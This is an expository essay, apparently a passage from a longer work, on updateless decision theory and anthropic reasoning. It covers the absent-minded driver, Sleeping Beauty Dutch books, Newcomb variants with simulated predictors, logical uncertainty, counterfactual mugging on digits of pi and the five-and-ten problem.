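An agent using UDT keeps to the best plan by never asking which observer it is. Most people do ask, and act on the answer. Whether they can still carry out the plan they would have made beforehand depends on the combination of their rules for belief and choice. A few theorems show which combinations allow this, and most of them originate in a puzzle about an absent-minded driver.

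### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar planning his drive home. He has to leave the highway at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and driving past both exits leads to a motel, worth 1. The two intersections look the same, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

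If he must plan without using chance, he can always leave, which gets him 0, or always drive on, which gets him 1. So he plans to drive on. But when he reaches an intersection, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so he expects leaving now to get him ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. His preferences haven't changed since he was in the bar, and he always knew he would reach an intersection, yet he wants to change the plan.

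He can do better by randomising. If he drives on with probability p at each intersection, independently, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p². This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Suppose he is at an intersection, following that plan. He reaches the first intersection on every trip and the second on a fraction p = 2/3 of trips. Under SIA he weights the two intersections by how often he is at each, 1 to p, so his credence that he is at the first is 1/(1 + p) = 3/5.

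If he follows CDT, he treats his behaviour at the other intersection as fixed. Leaving now is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. If he drives on and this is the first intersection, he can expect 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 from the second; if this is the second, he gets 1. Driving on is also worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon the plan.

This follows from the slope of the plan's expected value, 4p − 3p². For any p, leaving is worth 4p/(1 + p) and driving on is worth (4 − 2p)/(1 + p). Driving on is therefore better by (4 − 6p)/(1 + p), and the numerator, 4 − 6p, is that slope. So the driver wants to drive on whenever a slightly higher p would have made a better plan, wants to leave whenever a slightly lower p would have, and is indifferent only at p = 2/3.

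An evidential decision theorist with the same credences does worse. He takes his decision now as evidence of what he does at the other intersection, so he evaluates each p as if it applied to both. A given p is worth 4p − 3p² from the first intersection and 4 − 3p from the second. Weighting these by his credences gives (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is highest at p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. He calculates that this is worth 1.67, compared with 1.60 for staying at 2/3, so he switches. Judged from the bar, the switch lowers the value of his plan from 1.33 to 1.28.

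Every trip with a payoff above zero passes both intersections, so his calculation counts that payoff twice. It then divides by the average number of intersections per trip, 1 + p. Driving on less often shrinks the divisor, which makes a low p look better than it is. He could instead hold his credence fixed while comparing values of p, and look for a p that is best given the credence it produces. Piccione and Rubinstein found that this leads him to drive on only 4/9 of the time, for an expected payoff of about 1.19.

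EDT tells the driver to keep to his plan if he forms his beliefs by a different rule, SSA with the narrowest reference class. This class contains only moments at which he has exactly his present evidence. Under this rule, which I'll call narrow SSA, he rules out any trip on which nobody ever has that evidence and doesn't change the relative odds of the others. Every trip includes an intersection, so he rules out nothing. Each p therefore has an expected value of 4p − 3p², as it did in the bar, and the plan he made there is still best.

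Narrow SSA doesn't suit CDT, though. Someone who splits the probability of each two-intersection trip equally between its two intersections has a credence of 1 − p/2 in the first, which is 2/3 under the plan. Leaving is then worth 4/3 and driving on 5/3, so the causal driver drives on too often. These are the plans that each combination settles on, with their values as judged from the bar:

| | SIA | Narrow SSA |
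|---|---|---|
| CDT | p = 2/3, worth 1.333 | p ≈ 0.74, worth 1.316 |
| EDT | p ≈ 0.53, worth 1.275 | p = 2/3, worth 1.333 |

### From one driver to forgetful agents in general

Piccione and Rubinstein proved the result for CDT with SIA. In any decision problem of this type, an ex ante optimal policy passes the test that the causal driver applied at the intersection. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) state both pairings most fully in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, where they call the SIA rule "generalised thirding" and narrow SSA "generalised double halving". A double halver answers 1/2 in Sleeping Beauty and still answers 1/2 on learning that it is Monday, unlike the halfer whose confidence rises to 2/3.

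Their setting is a finite tree of choices and chance events, with a single agent who has the same preferences throughout. The agent can't tell some points in the tree apart, has to use the same probabilities at all of those points, and randomises afresh each time. Under these conditions:

- Every ex ante optimal policy is one that an agent with EDT and narrow SSA has no reason to leave.
- Every policy that such an agent has no reason to leave is also one that an agent with CDT and SIA has no reason to leave.

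Neither statement holds in reverse. A policy's expected payoff is always a polynomial in the agent's probabilities, as 4p − 3p² was for the driver. CDT with SIA amounts to checking the slope of this polynomial, which at the maximum is not positive in any permitted direction. EDT with narrow SSA amounts to comparing the polynomial's values, but only while varying the agent's behaviour in one kind of situation and holding it fixed everywhere else. The policy with the highest expected payoff passes both checks, but policies with lower expected payoffs can pass them too.

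Tewolde and colleagues give an example with two kinds of situation. In one, the agent goes left, centre or right with probabilities l, c and r; in the other, it picks X or Y with probabilities x and y. The expected payoff is 5lrx + ry. "Always centre, and X" has a payoff of 0, but CDT with SIA permits it because a single departure to the left or right still earns nothing. EDT with narrow SSA rules it out, because going left half the time and right half the time raises the expected payoff to 5/4. Yet both combinations permit "always right, and Y", which has a payoff of only 1. To reach 5/4 from there, the agent would have to change its behaviour in both kinds of situation at once.

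The agent that asked for $10 because it expected to have asked for $10 on the other side of the coin is stuck in the same way. UDT1.1 avoids this by choosing a whole policy. The theorems therefore show that an updating agent can stick to the best plan once it has one, but not that it will find that plan.

The two pairings accept different policies only if the agent can have exactly the same evidence twice in one history, as the driver does on the highway and Beauty does on tails. Such repetition is rare for people, but Tewolde and colleagues point to programs for which it would be common, such as a recommendation system that runs on many phones that don't communicate with each other.

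Piccione and Rubinstein were cautious about their result. They saw some appeal both in assuming that a choice does not affect your other choices and in assuming that you will do the same every time, but thought neither assumption universally valid. They also raised the possibility that the whole calculation is inappropriate. In standard expected utility theory, a state of the world has to be independent of what you do. "I am at the second intersection" is not, because the driver can be there only if he drove past the first.

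### Betting against Beauty

The driver departs from his plan without anyone trying to exploit him. A bookmaker can make the loss more obvious. Piccione and Rubinstein considered an agent in a problem with the same structure as Sleeping Beauty. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to being in the branch with one waking, so it accepts a bet that wins $1.10 in that branch and loses $1 in the other. But in the other branch it wakes twice and accepts the bet each time, so it has an even chance of winning $1.10 or losing $2.

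Hitchcock (2004) and Briggs (2010) each constructed a Dutch book, a set of bets in which this sort of mistake guarantees a loss. In both, a bookmaker explains the whole arrangement to Beauty in advance, then offers her one bet on Sunday and another at every waking.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Hitchcock: Sunday bet | −$15 | +$15 |
| Hitchcock: bet at each waking | +$10 | −$10, twice |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |
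| Briggs: Sunday bet | +$15 | −$15 |
| Briggs: bet at each waking | −$20 | +$5, twice |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

The bookmaker adds a few cents to each bet, so that Beauty accepts if she is otherwise indifferent. She therefore takes either Sunday bet, since the coin is fair. What she does on waking depends on both her credence and her decision theory. A causal decision theorist counts only the bet in front of her, while an evidential decision theorist assumes that on tails she will take it at the other waking too. This is what each waking bet is worth to her, before the added cents:

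| Decision theory and credence in heads | Hitchcock's waking bet | Briggs's waking bet |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, 1/2 | $0, accepts | −$7.50 |
| CDT, 1/3 | −$3.33 | −$3.33 |
| EDT, 1/2 | −$5 | −$5 |
| EDT, 1/3 | −$10 | $0, accepts |

Hitchcock's bets guarantee a loss for a halfer who uses causal decision theory, and Briggs's bets do so for a thirder who uses evidential decision theory. Causal thirders and evidential halfers refuse both sets of bets. Briggs also proved that no series of bets of this type can guarantee them a loss, provided that Beauty decides the same way whenever her evidence is the same and that accepting a bet gives her no evidence about the coin.

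To see why, let P be a world's probability before the experiment, N the number of wakings in it and X the bet's payoff at each waking. Someone choosing on Sunday would sum P × N × X over the possible worlds. A causal decision theorist who uses SIA includes the factor N in her credences. An evidential decision theorist who keeps a credence of 1/2 includes it in her payoffs, because she expects to win or lose the bet N times. If Beauty combines EDT with SIA, she multiplies by N twice, and if she combines CDT with a credence of 1/2, she leaves N out.

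The two successful combinations both give a top price of £2/3 for a ticket that pays £1 on tails, the same price Armstrong found for a Beauty who adds up her gains. The evidential thirder would pay up to £4/5, and the causal halfer up to £1/2.

Briggs reached the same pairing by scoring beliefs for accuracy rather than by considering bets. Suppose Beauty's penalty at each waking is the squared distance between her credence and the truth. A credence of 1/3 minimizes her expected total penalty over all her wakings, while 1/2 minimizes her expected average penalty. Briggs argued that causal decision theorists have reason to care about the total and evidential decision theorists about the average.

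EDT's fit with narrow SSA is the more fragile of the two. In a variant by Michael Titelbaum, Beauty sees a piece of paper when she wakes, red on one day and blue on the other, and a separate die roll decides the order. She is certain to see red at some point on tails, but has only an even chance of seeing it on heads. Under narrow SSA, seeing red therefore lowers her credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/3, and so does seeing blue.

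This would do no harm if she treated her choice on seeing red as independent of her choice on seeing blue. But the colours are irrelevant, and she may well expect to decide the same way in both cases. Then she again multiplies twice by the number of wakings, and she is sure to lose money on Briggs's pair of bets. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, argues that evidential decision theorists can be exploited in this way whether they are halfers or thirders. His argument assumes that acts are evidence about decisions made with different but "symmetric" information. Evidential decision theorists could deny this, but they would give up much of what attracts them to EDT, because this is the sort of correlation that makes people cooperate with a near-copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

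### Newcomb's problem for someone who might be the prediction

The cases so far have involved exact copies and no predictions. In counterfactual mugging, CDT could recommend paying if you thought you might be the predictor's simulation. The same uncertainty can also change what CDT recommends in Newcomb's problem.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) begins with an agent who gives equal probability to being the simulation and to being the person outside it. If you are the simulation, taking one box causes the being to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If you are outside, taking one box costs you $1,000. The expected gain from taking one box is therefore ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500, so CDT recommends it. Again, this holds only if the simulated agent cares about how much money the person outside gets.

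The rule for assigning self-locating probabilities matters when the predictor is less accurate. Cooper and colleagues model a predictor that is right 75% of the time with a coin toss. On heads, the predictor fills the box at random. On tails, it simulates you and acts on the result. You therefore make one decision on heads and two on tails, as Beauty does. The probability that you are the simulation is 1/3 under SIA and 1/4 for a halfer.

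With $1,000 in the transparent box, either credence leads a causal decision theorist to take one box. If the box holds $400,000 instead, the plan to take one box is worth $750,000 beforehand, and the plan to take both is worth $250,000 + $400,000 = $650,000. Under SIA, the advantage of taking one box is 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $400,000, or about $66,700. For the halfer, taking one box is worth $50,000 less than taking both, so the halfer takes both. SIA agrees with the better plan because, as in the highway case, its figure is the difference between the two plans, $100,000, divided by the average number of decisions, 1.5.

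The general question is whether every predictor, or every person who thinks like you, is equivalent to some arrangement of simulations. Cooper and colleagues describe the other party by a function F, so that if you do something with probability p, they do it with probability F(p). They offer four constructions:

- **Exact simulation.** The other party samples your choice a fixed number of times and responds to the results. This is possible exactly when F is a polynomial that can be written, in terms of the probabilities of your acts, without negative coefficients.
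- **Approximation.** If F is continuous, a large enough number of samples can imitate it as closely as you like. The best policies for the imitations approach the best policies for the real problem.
- **Local simulation.** The simulations may differ according to which policy you have, and need only reproduce the effect of small changes to it. This works wherever F is differentiable, meaning that it has a definite slope.
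- **Generalised generalised thirding.** This drops the simulations. You weight each place you might be by how strongly the behaviour there responds to your policy. It also requires F to be differentiable.

In each case CDT endorses the ex ante optimal policy, or in the second case policies that get ever closer to it. Endorsing a policy is again weaker than choosing it, as one of the paper's examples shows. Dorothea and her twin Theodora face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if she alone defects and 0 if she alone cooperates. Theodora decides at two wakings, doesn't remember the first at the second, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. She thinks much as Dorothea does but is less decisive. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates at each waking with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

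This would happen if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea and followed the majority five times in six. Two wakings make six simulations, so SIA gives Dorothea a 6/7 chance of being one of them. CDT then endorses three policies. Cooperating with probability of about 0.88 is the best policy available and is worth about 2.19. Always defecting is worth 2.08. Cooperating with probability of about 0.36 is the worst policy available and is worth 1.68.

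Two conditions are indispensable: the other party must randomise independently on each occasion, and F must be continuous. A being that filled the box only for people who were certain to take one box would violate continuity, since a tiny change in your policy could determine whether the box is filled. If F can jump like this, there is at least one problem whose best policy CDT can't endorse under any reasonable credences. "Reasonable" here means that you give some probability to being an exact copy of yourself that may exist, believe that your choice influences what that copy does, and give no probability to being somewhere that certainly doesn't exist.

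A causal decision theorist might also reject the ex ante optimal policy as the target, because Cooper and colleagues define it by conditioning on the policy, which is how EDT evaluates policies. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem based its prediction on your DNA, CDT would recommend planning to take both boxes at any time after your birth. The simulation argument gives a causal decision theorist a reason to take one box only if they might be the simulation that produces the prediction.

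It is hard to know what would settle that, and the constructions don't give a unique answer. In a second version of the twins' problem, Dorothea may follow CDT's advice under quite different beliefs. Local simulation allows her a credence of 1/3 that she is Dorothea, and generalised generalised thirding allows 1/6.

With either set of credences, CDT endorses the best policy in that version, which is to always cooperate. Because the credences can differ by a factor of two without changing the recommendation, they look more like devices for getting the right choice than estimates of where Dorothea is.

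### Whether beliefs should suit a decision theory

Anthony DiGiovanni argues in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* that someone who finds both EDT and SIA convincing doesn't have to give up either, though the results so far seem to require it. DiGiovanni starts with Briggs's bets. If Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, she will see that the two bets together lose money and commit to taking only the first. If she can't, she has already taken the first bet by the time she wakes. The second is worth taking given what she now believes, and refusing it wouldn't undo the first. Behaving differently in the two cases isn't inconsistent, because EDT ranks only the acts open to her at the time.

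A related complaint is that EDT with updating counts the same evidence twice. In Paul Christiano's example, you think a mathematical statement is 50% likely to be true, and then a calculator that is right 99% of the time reports that it is true. Betting on the statement at 99% odds seems appropriate. But if many people like you hold such calculators, and you care about all of them equally, you will accept a bet at 99.9% if you follow EDT with updating. DiGiovanni sees no principled objection to this. The probability that the statement is true and the number of people who will choose as you do are separate considerations, and on this view a good decision takes account of both.

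DiGiovanni also points out that it would be strange for beliefs to depend on a decision theory. If you became more confident in EDT, you would have to change your mind about how a coin had landed. The bad bets arise only if Beauty cares about her other wakings as much as the present one, so she would also have to change her mind about the coin if she came to care less about them. Someone who made only one decision in their life, and never met a bookmaker, would presumably still have beliefs about the world.

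DiGiovanni derives both SIA and the broad form of SSA from one formula. The probability of finding yourself in a given world with your present evidence is the probability that you exist there, multiplied by the share of its observers who have that evidence. If you were certain to exist in any such world, the formula gives SSA with all observers in the reference class. If your chance of existing is proportional to the number of observers, it gives SIA. The dispute then becomes one about how likely you were to exist, which is no easier to settle but is a question about belief.

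The reply about binding yourself is less convincing for the driver, who has no earlier bet to regret. He makes a plan, learns nothing he didn't expect, and abandons it for one that is about 4% worse on average. DiGiovanni could say that the driver should have bound himself in the bar, and that if he couldn't, he should accept the loss. Someone who thinks that choices simply ought to be best according to a prior will find this unsatisfactory, and DiGiovanni grants that such a person can't be shown to be wrong.

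On the other point, DiGiovanni seems to be right. A guaranteed loss shows that a belief and a decision theory don't work together, but not which of them is wrong. CDT with SIA and EDT with narrow SSA refuse the same losing bets, so we can't use Beauty's success at betting to decide which pair she ought to have. For people who want to keep to their plans, an answer about belief does constrain the answer about choice, which supports the reading that each problem needs results from the other. But this doesn't make them one problem, just as a rectangle's area connects its width and height without making them one quantity.

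Either the probability or the decision theory therefore has to be settled by something other than betting. Ackermans (2024), in *Sleeping Beauty*, argues for 1/3 using an analogy in which Beauty has a lucid dream on each day. The argument relies on ordinary conditioning, a principle of indifference and the rule that credences should match known chances. Milano, in *Bayesian Beauty*, also derives 1/3 within a standard Bayesian framework. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, however, argues that a halfer (someone who answers 1/2) who falls for a Dutch book needn't be irrational.

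In the coloured-papers case, the paper Beauty sees carries no information about the coin or the day, so it shouldn't affect her credence in heads. Yet whichever colour she sees, a double halver moves from 1/2 to 1/3, while a thirder stays at 1/3. Briggs took this instability as a reason to prefer the thirder's rule and, because that rule goes with CDT, to prefer CDT to EDT. Briggs thought this reason might be weak, since people are so rarely in Beauty's position.

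## Dependence: where updateless choice needs probabilities for mathematical facts

Cooper and colleagues gave their agent the function F, which describes how the other party responds to its policy. A UDT agent usually has to work this out itself. If the other party is a program, its response is a mathematical fact that the agent may not have time to calculate. So updateless choice seems to need a theory of logical uncertainty, though how much it needs one varies a lot from problem to problem.

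### The step Dai left open

Dai's world-program for counterfactual mugging has two branches. On heads, it runs S and takes $100 if S returns "give $100", so the agent can easily see how its output affects that branch. On tails, it runs Omega_Predict to predict what S would do on heads. To value this branch, the agent has to analyze Omega_Predict and estimate how its output varies with the output of S. *Towards a New Decision Theory* omits the code for Omega_Predict. Dai assumed that a "mathematical intuition subroutine" would estimate that paying makes a prediction of payment likely enough to justify paying.

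The increase in likelihood is the quantity d from the earlier calculation, where paying was better if d was more than one percentage point. If S and Omega_Predict are both fixed programs, logic already determines what they return, so d measures only the agent's ignorance of a calculation's result. Dai called how to handle such ignorance an open problem, and treated even maximising expected utility as a placeholder in case it turned out to be the wrong way to deal with mathematical uncertainty.

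The subroutine has to assign probabilities to unknown mathematical facts, such as a distant digit of pi. It also has to estimate what would follow if S returned each of its possible outputs. Since S will return only one, this second task requires logical counterfactuals, which are statements about what would follow if a fixed computation gave an output it does not give. A theory that handles the first task well might still handle the second badly.

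### Imperfect copies and predictors

Updateless choice needs little from the subroutine when the copies are exact. On tails, Beauty runs the same program on the same input at both wakings, and a very short proof shows that the outputs are the same. Armstrong could therefore price her tickets using only the coin's probability and her values.

Suppose your opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma makes the same move as you with probability m. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating is worth 2m and defecting is worth m + 3(1 − m) = 3 − 2m, so cooperating is better if m is above 3/4. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent that matches you 80% of the time. Cooperating is then worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4. At 70%, cooperating is worth 1.4 and defecting 1.6.

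In their example, a random device makes the opponent do the opposite of what you do one time in five. If the opponent were instead a different program, similar to yours in some respects, you would have to get the 80% by comparing the programs. Soares and Fallenstein doubt that anyone knows how to do this in general. The agent would have to recognise its own algorithm even if it were disguised or written in another programming language. It would also have to work out how its choice bears on programs that don't contain its algorithm, such as an opponent acting on a rough model of the agent. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that you fully control your exact copies and that this control drops off sharply as the correlation weakens, but they don't know how that would work.

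In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the difficulty by specifying the connections by hand. The theory, a close relative of UDT, evaluates an act by supposing that the agent's decision function returns it. For a Newcomb predictor with 99% accuracy, they draw a graph in which the prediction depends on that function. Using this graph, the agent takes one box.

Yudkowsky and Soares then turn to the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion makes people like smoking and also tends to give them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. An agent following EDT can reuse its probabilities from Newcomb's problem, with only the labels changed, and it refuses to smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares draw no connection from the decision function to the cancer, so their agent smokes. Their answers to both problems seem sensible, but the correlations are the same in both. The difference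 in the answers therefore comes from the graph, and they have no procedure for finding the right one. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz complains that they don't explain how to compute the probabilities the theory needs.

The gap is more obvious when two agents reason about each other. In a 2009 discussion of UDT, the economist Robin Hanson raised a case in which A can cheat B, and B can then punish A, though punishing also harms B. If A can predict B, B has a reason to be an agent that punishes, since A will then not cheat. But Dai pointed out that A can reason in the same way and decide to cheat whatever B does, expecting B to foresee this and see no point in punishing. Dai had said earlier in the discussion that the key missing ingredient was a theory of logical uncertainty that would explain how different agents' computations are correlated.

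Another participant in the discussion wanted a logical theory of how processes interact, and thought it was a mistake to focus on "uncertainty". Dai replied that asking how two agents are correlated seemed to be the same type of question as asking how probable it is that P ≠ NP, an unproven conjecture in computer science.

The comparison seems right but incomplete. An agent that hasn't decided yet can be unsure of its own output, just as it can be unsure whether P ≠ NP. It could assign a probability to each combination of its own move and its opponent's, and use these to work out how likely the opponent is to cooperate if the agent cooperates. But the smoking lesion problem shows that the agent needs to know more than the correlation. It also has to know whether it should treat the correlated event as depending on its choice.

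The question may be avoidable for very good predictors. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that you could base your choice in Newcomb's problem on anything you like, such as whether a childhood friend's name has an even number of letters. A being that predicts you reliably would therefore need a simulation so detailed that it amounts to another copy of you. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) likewise analyses a predictor that simulates your thoughts and is just short of perfectly accurate, so you may be either the real participant or the simulated one. On this approach, self-locating belief explains much of what would otherwise require a theory of logical correlation.

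This doesn't help much with mediocre predictors. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of programmers who know an agent's inner workings well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them. They might do this without running anything like a copy of the agent. Cooper and colleagues can replace many such predictors with an arrangement of simulations, but only after someone has specified F.

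### A digit of pi in place of the coin

Yudkowsky's original green-room puzzle used an unknown binary digit of pi instead of a coin. Suppose that a 1 stands for heads, so if the digit is 1, most of the rooms are green. Under SIA, waking in a green room is then evidence that the digit is 1. The calculation is the same as for a coin, except that the initial 50% is a logical probability. Anthropic reasoning therefore also needs an account of logical uncertainty when the number of observers depends on a mathematical fact.

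Pi also differs from a coin in that you could compute the digit in your room. If it is 1, the deal is certain to bring the group $12, and if it is 0, to cost it $52. Everyone who does the calculation correctly gets the same answer, so you can all accept if the digit is 1 and refuse if it is 0. Judged from before the calculation, this plan is worth ½ × $12 = $6, compared with nothing for always refusing. Updating on the calculation therefore leads to a good bet, unlike updating on the colour of your room.

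In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Vladimir Nesov, who devised counterfactual mugging, describes a case where the calculation does harm. Omega has found that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8, and because 8 is even, it asks you for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you would have paid in the even case.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too* contains an argument for paying. An AI that can't compute the millionth digit of pi has to write a program that will face this mugging with that digit. The program will be able to compute it. To the AI, having the program pay is a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, for an expected value of $4,950. So it writes a program that pays. If the digit is even, the program will find this out and pay anyway, even though an odd digit now looks as impossible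 as 2 + 2 = 5.

Here are the values of three problems for someone who thinks the two possible results are equally likely:

| | Best plan without computing the digit | Computing it, then acting on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain bet: win $10,000 if odd, lose $100 if even | Accept: $4,950 | Accept only if odd: $5,000 |
| Green rooms | Refuse: $0 | Accept only if the digit is 1: $6 |
| Nesov's mugging | Pay: $4,950 | Refuse if even: $0 |

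An agent would do worse in the first two cases if it never used its calculations, and much worse in the third if it always used them. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* also concludes that the agent should compute the digit for the plain bet and pay in the mugging.

The mugging has the same stakes as the plain bet and differs only in how Omega decides what you would have done. Suppose your rule is to compute the digit and pay only if it is odd. If the digit is odd and Omega simply runs your program, it will see you pay and give you $10,000. If the digit is even, you keep your $100. The rule is then worth $5,000, as in the plain bet. Nesov's Omega instead finds the part of your program that checks whether the digit is odd, replaces its answer with "false", and runs the altered program, which does not pay, so you get nothing.

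One objection to this set-up is that no fact determines what your program would do if an odd digit were even. It depends on how Omega alters the program, and a different Omega might alter it differently. A commenter asked whether Nesov would also pay if Omega based its decision on whether 0 is even. Nesov thought the two cases differed in degree. Few of your other beliefs depend on the parity of a remote digit, so it is fairly clear what to change, whereas almost all of them depend on basic arithmetic.

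Dai suggested that this mugging might really be about an agent's uncertainty over its own source code. Suppose Omega runs altered copies of you. If you calculate that the digit is even, then either it is even, or it is odd and you are a copy whose calculation Omega has changed. You can't tell which, so you should act as if you don't know the digit. This gives you a reason to pay even if you don't care about impossible worlds, because your uncertainty is now about which copy you are.

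An agent that doesn't accept that it might be an altered copy has to decide which state of ignorance to make its choice from. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* suggests a "logical prior" that the agent inherits from creators who couldn't calculate the digit. An agent whose creators had already looked it up would then refuse to pay, while an otherwise identical agent with less well-informed creators would pay. Another suggestion was to count a mathematical fact as a coin only if it is much harder to prove than facts about the agent's behaviour. Nobody would have agreed in advance to a bet on whether 1 = 1, so an agent has no earlier agreement to honour in that case.

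A less obvious version of the problem arises in bargaining. Suppose a digit of pi determines whether a paperclip maximizer or a staple maximizer gets control of a universe. Whichever gets control can make 10¹⁰ of its own item or 10²⁰ of the other's. Before either knows the digit, both would gain by agreeing that the winner will make the loser's item. Once the paperclip maximizer has computed the digit and found that it won, keeping the agreement gets it no paperclips.

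*A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* raises the same difficulty for people with different values who are building an AI together. They could decide now how much weight to give each person's values, but the weights will probably look wrong once they know more mathematics. They could instead let the AI choose the weights later, when it knows more, or bargain while pretending to know even less than they do now.

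Some people would refuse to pay in Nesov's mugging. One commenter argued that UDT works with a fixed collection of worlds, in which an agent that makes an observation learns only where it is. An agent that makes a mathematical discovery learns something about the worlds themselves, so the reason for ignoring observations may not extend to mathematical discoveries. Demski and Garrabrant raise the related problem that choosing by an earlier self's judgement makes sense only if that self could foresee every situation. An agent smaller than its world will keep thinking of possibilities that its earlier self never considered.

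A theory of logical uncertainty would justify the 50% in these calculations. But it wouldn't determine how much of its later reasoning an agent should disregard, and whether the agent pays depends on that.

### Five dollars or ten

Logical counterfactuals cause trouble even without predictors, copies or unknown digits. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the agent knows its own program and the program of its world, which pays it the value of the bill it takes. It looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds one where x is greater than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10.

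You would expect the agent to find no such proof, since taking the $10 plainly pays more. But if it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5. Let P be the statement "if I take the 5, I get $5, and if I take the 10, I get $0". The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that P has a proof. The agent will find it and take the $5.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
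3. The agent doesn't take the $10. In formal logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this.
5. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, establishes that if such axioms prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", they also prove P.
6. So P does have a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

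No step contains an error, and further thought won't help the agent, because it has proved something true. But "if I take the $10, I get $0" is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10, so the agent can't use it to judge what would happen if it did.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that partly avoids this. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for a proof that some act leads to each one, and takes the first act for which it finds a proof. Against an identical opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it finds no proof that either act gets it 3, then finds a proof that cooperating gets it 2, so it cooperates. A proof that it won't take some act can't mislead it. Since anything follows from a falsehood, such a proof would imply that the act leads to the best outcome, and the procedure would then take that act or another that provably leads to the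 same outcome.

But the procedure can still give bad advice about other programs. Suppose a program always chooses Low, which is worth 1, when it could have chosen Medium for 2 or High for 3. The procedure can prove that the program doesn't choose Medium, so it can prove that if the program chooses Medium, it gets 3. The procedure may therefore recommend Medium. The procedure also requires unlimited computing power and a proof of exactly what each act leads to, which it can't get if the results depend on chance.

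An agent that uses probabilities needs the probability of each outcome given each act. If it follows the usual laws of probability and knows its own program, it is certain what it will do. The probability of anything given a different act is then 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. An agent with logical uncertainty could be unsure what it will do, and these probabilities would then be defined.

The probabilities could still be the wrong ones to use. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that is nearly certain to take the left-hand path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It reasons that if it went right, it would be malfunctioning and other things would probably go badly too, so it always goes left. Its probabilities are well defined, but they describe what goes along with an unlikely act, and the agent needs to know what would happen if it chose that act.

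One remedy is to make the agent take each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict, so that it can learn from the results. This often works, but not when other people respond to what the agent normally does. Suppose an excellent judge of character is interviewing applicants for a job as a security guard. The interviewer might not foresee a single random theft, so the theft might be profitable. But an applicant who learned from this to steal regularly would not get the job.

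Schwarz questions whether the agent needs to suppose anything impossible. The agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes one box", which might well be true, instead of supposing that a fixed mathematical function returns something it doesn't. This avoids the contradiction, but the agent would still need to work out how a predictor is likely to have responded to an agent of that kind.

People don't seem to have this difficulty. Even if you know you will take the $10, you can see that taking the $5 would leave you with $5. Demski and Garrabrant think people must be doing something that nobody yet understands. Soares and Fallenstein thought it plausible that a better understanding of logical uncertainty would help, but weren't sure that a satisfactory theory of logical counterfactuals exists.

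### An agent that can simulate its predictor

In 2010 Gary Drescher proposed a problem in which an agent loses because it can compute too much. The agent faces Newcomb's problem and has enough computing power to simulate the predictor. It runs the simulation and learns whether the opaque box contains $1,000,000. Either way, it treats the contents as fixed, so it takes both boxes. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can work out that an agent like this will always take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent gets $1,000, while one that could not run the simulation might have got $1,000,000.

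Soares and Fallenstein retell a similar game devised by Vladimir Slepnev. A person and a powerful agent following UDT each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. The person expects the agent to predict their number and choose whichever number then earns it the most, so they write 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1.

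*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives two exact versions of Drescher's problem. One party looks for proofs of any length in Peano arithmetic. The other looks only for proofs up to some large fixed length, but uses standard set theory, which has stronger axioms and can prove that the theorems of Peano arithmetic are true. The agent tries to prove that some act gets it the largest payoff, then the next largest, and so on.

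If the predictor uses arithmetic and the agent uses set theory, the agent can prove that it takes one box exactly when the predictor proves that it does. The agent concludes that taking one box earns $1,000,000, and finds no proof that any action earns more. So it takes one box, and the predictor proves this and fills the box.

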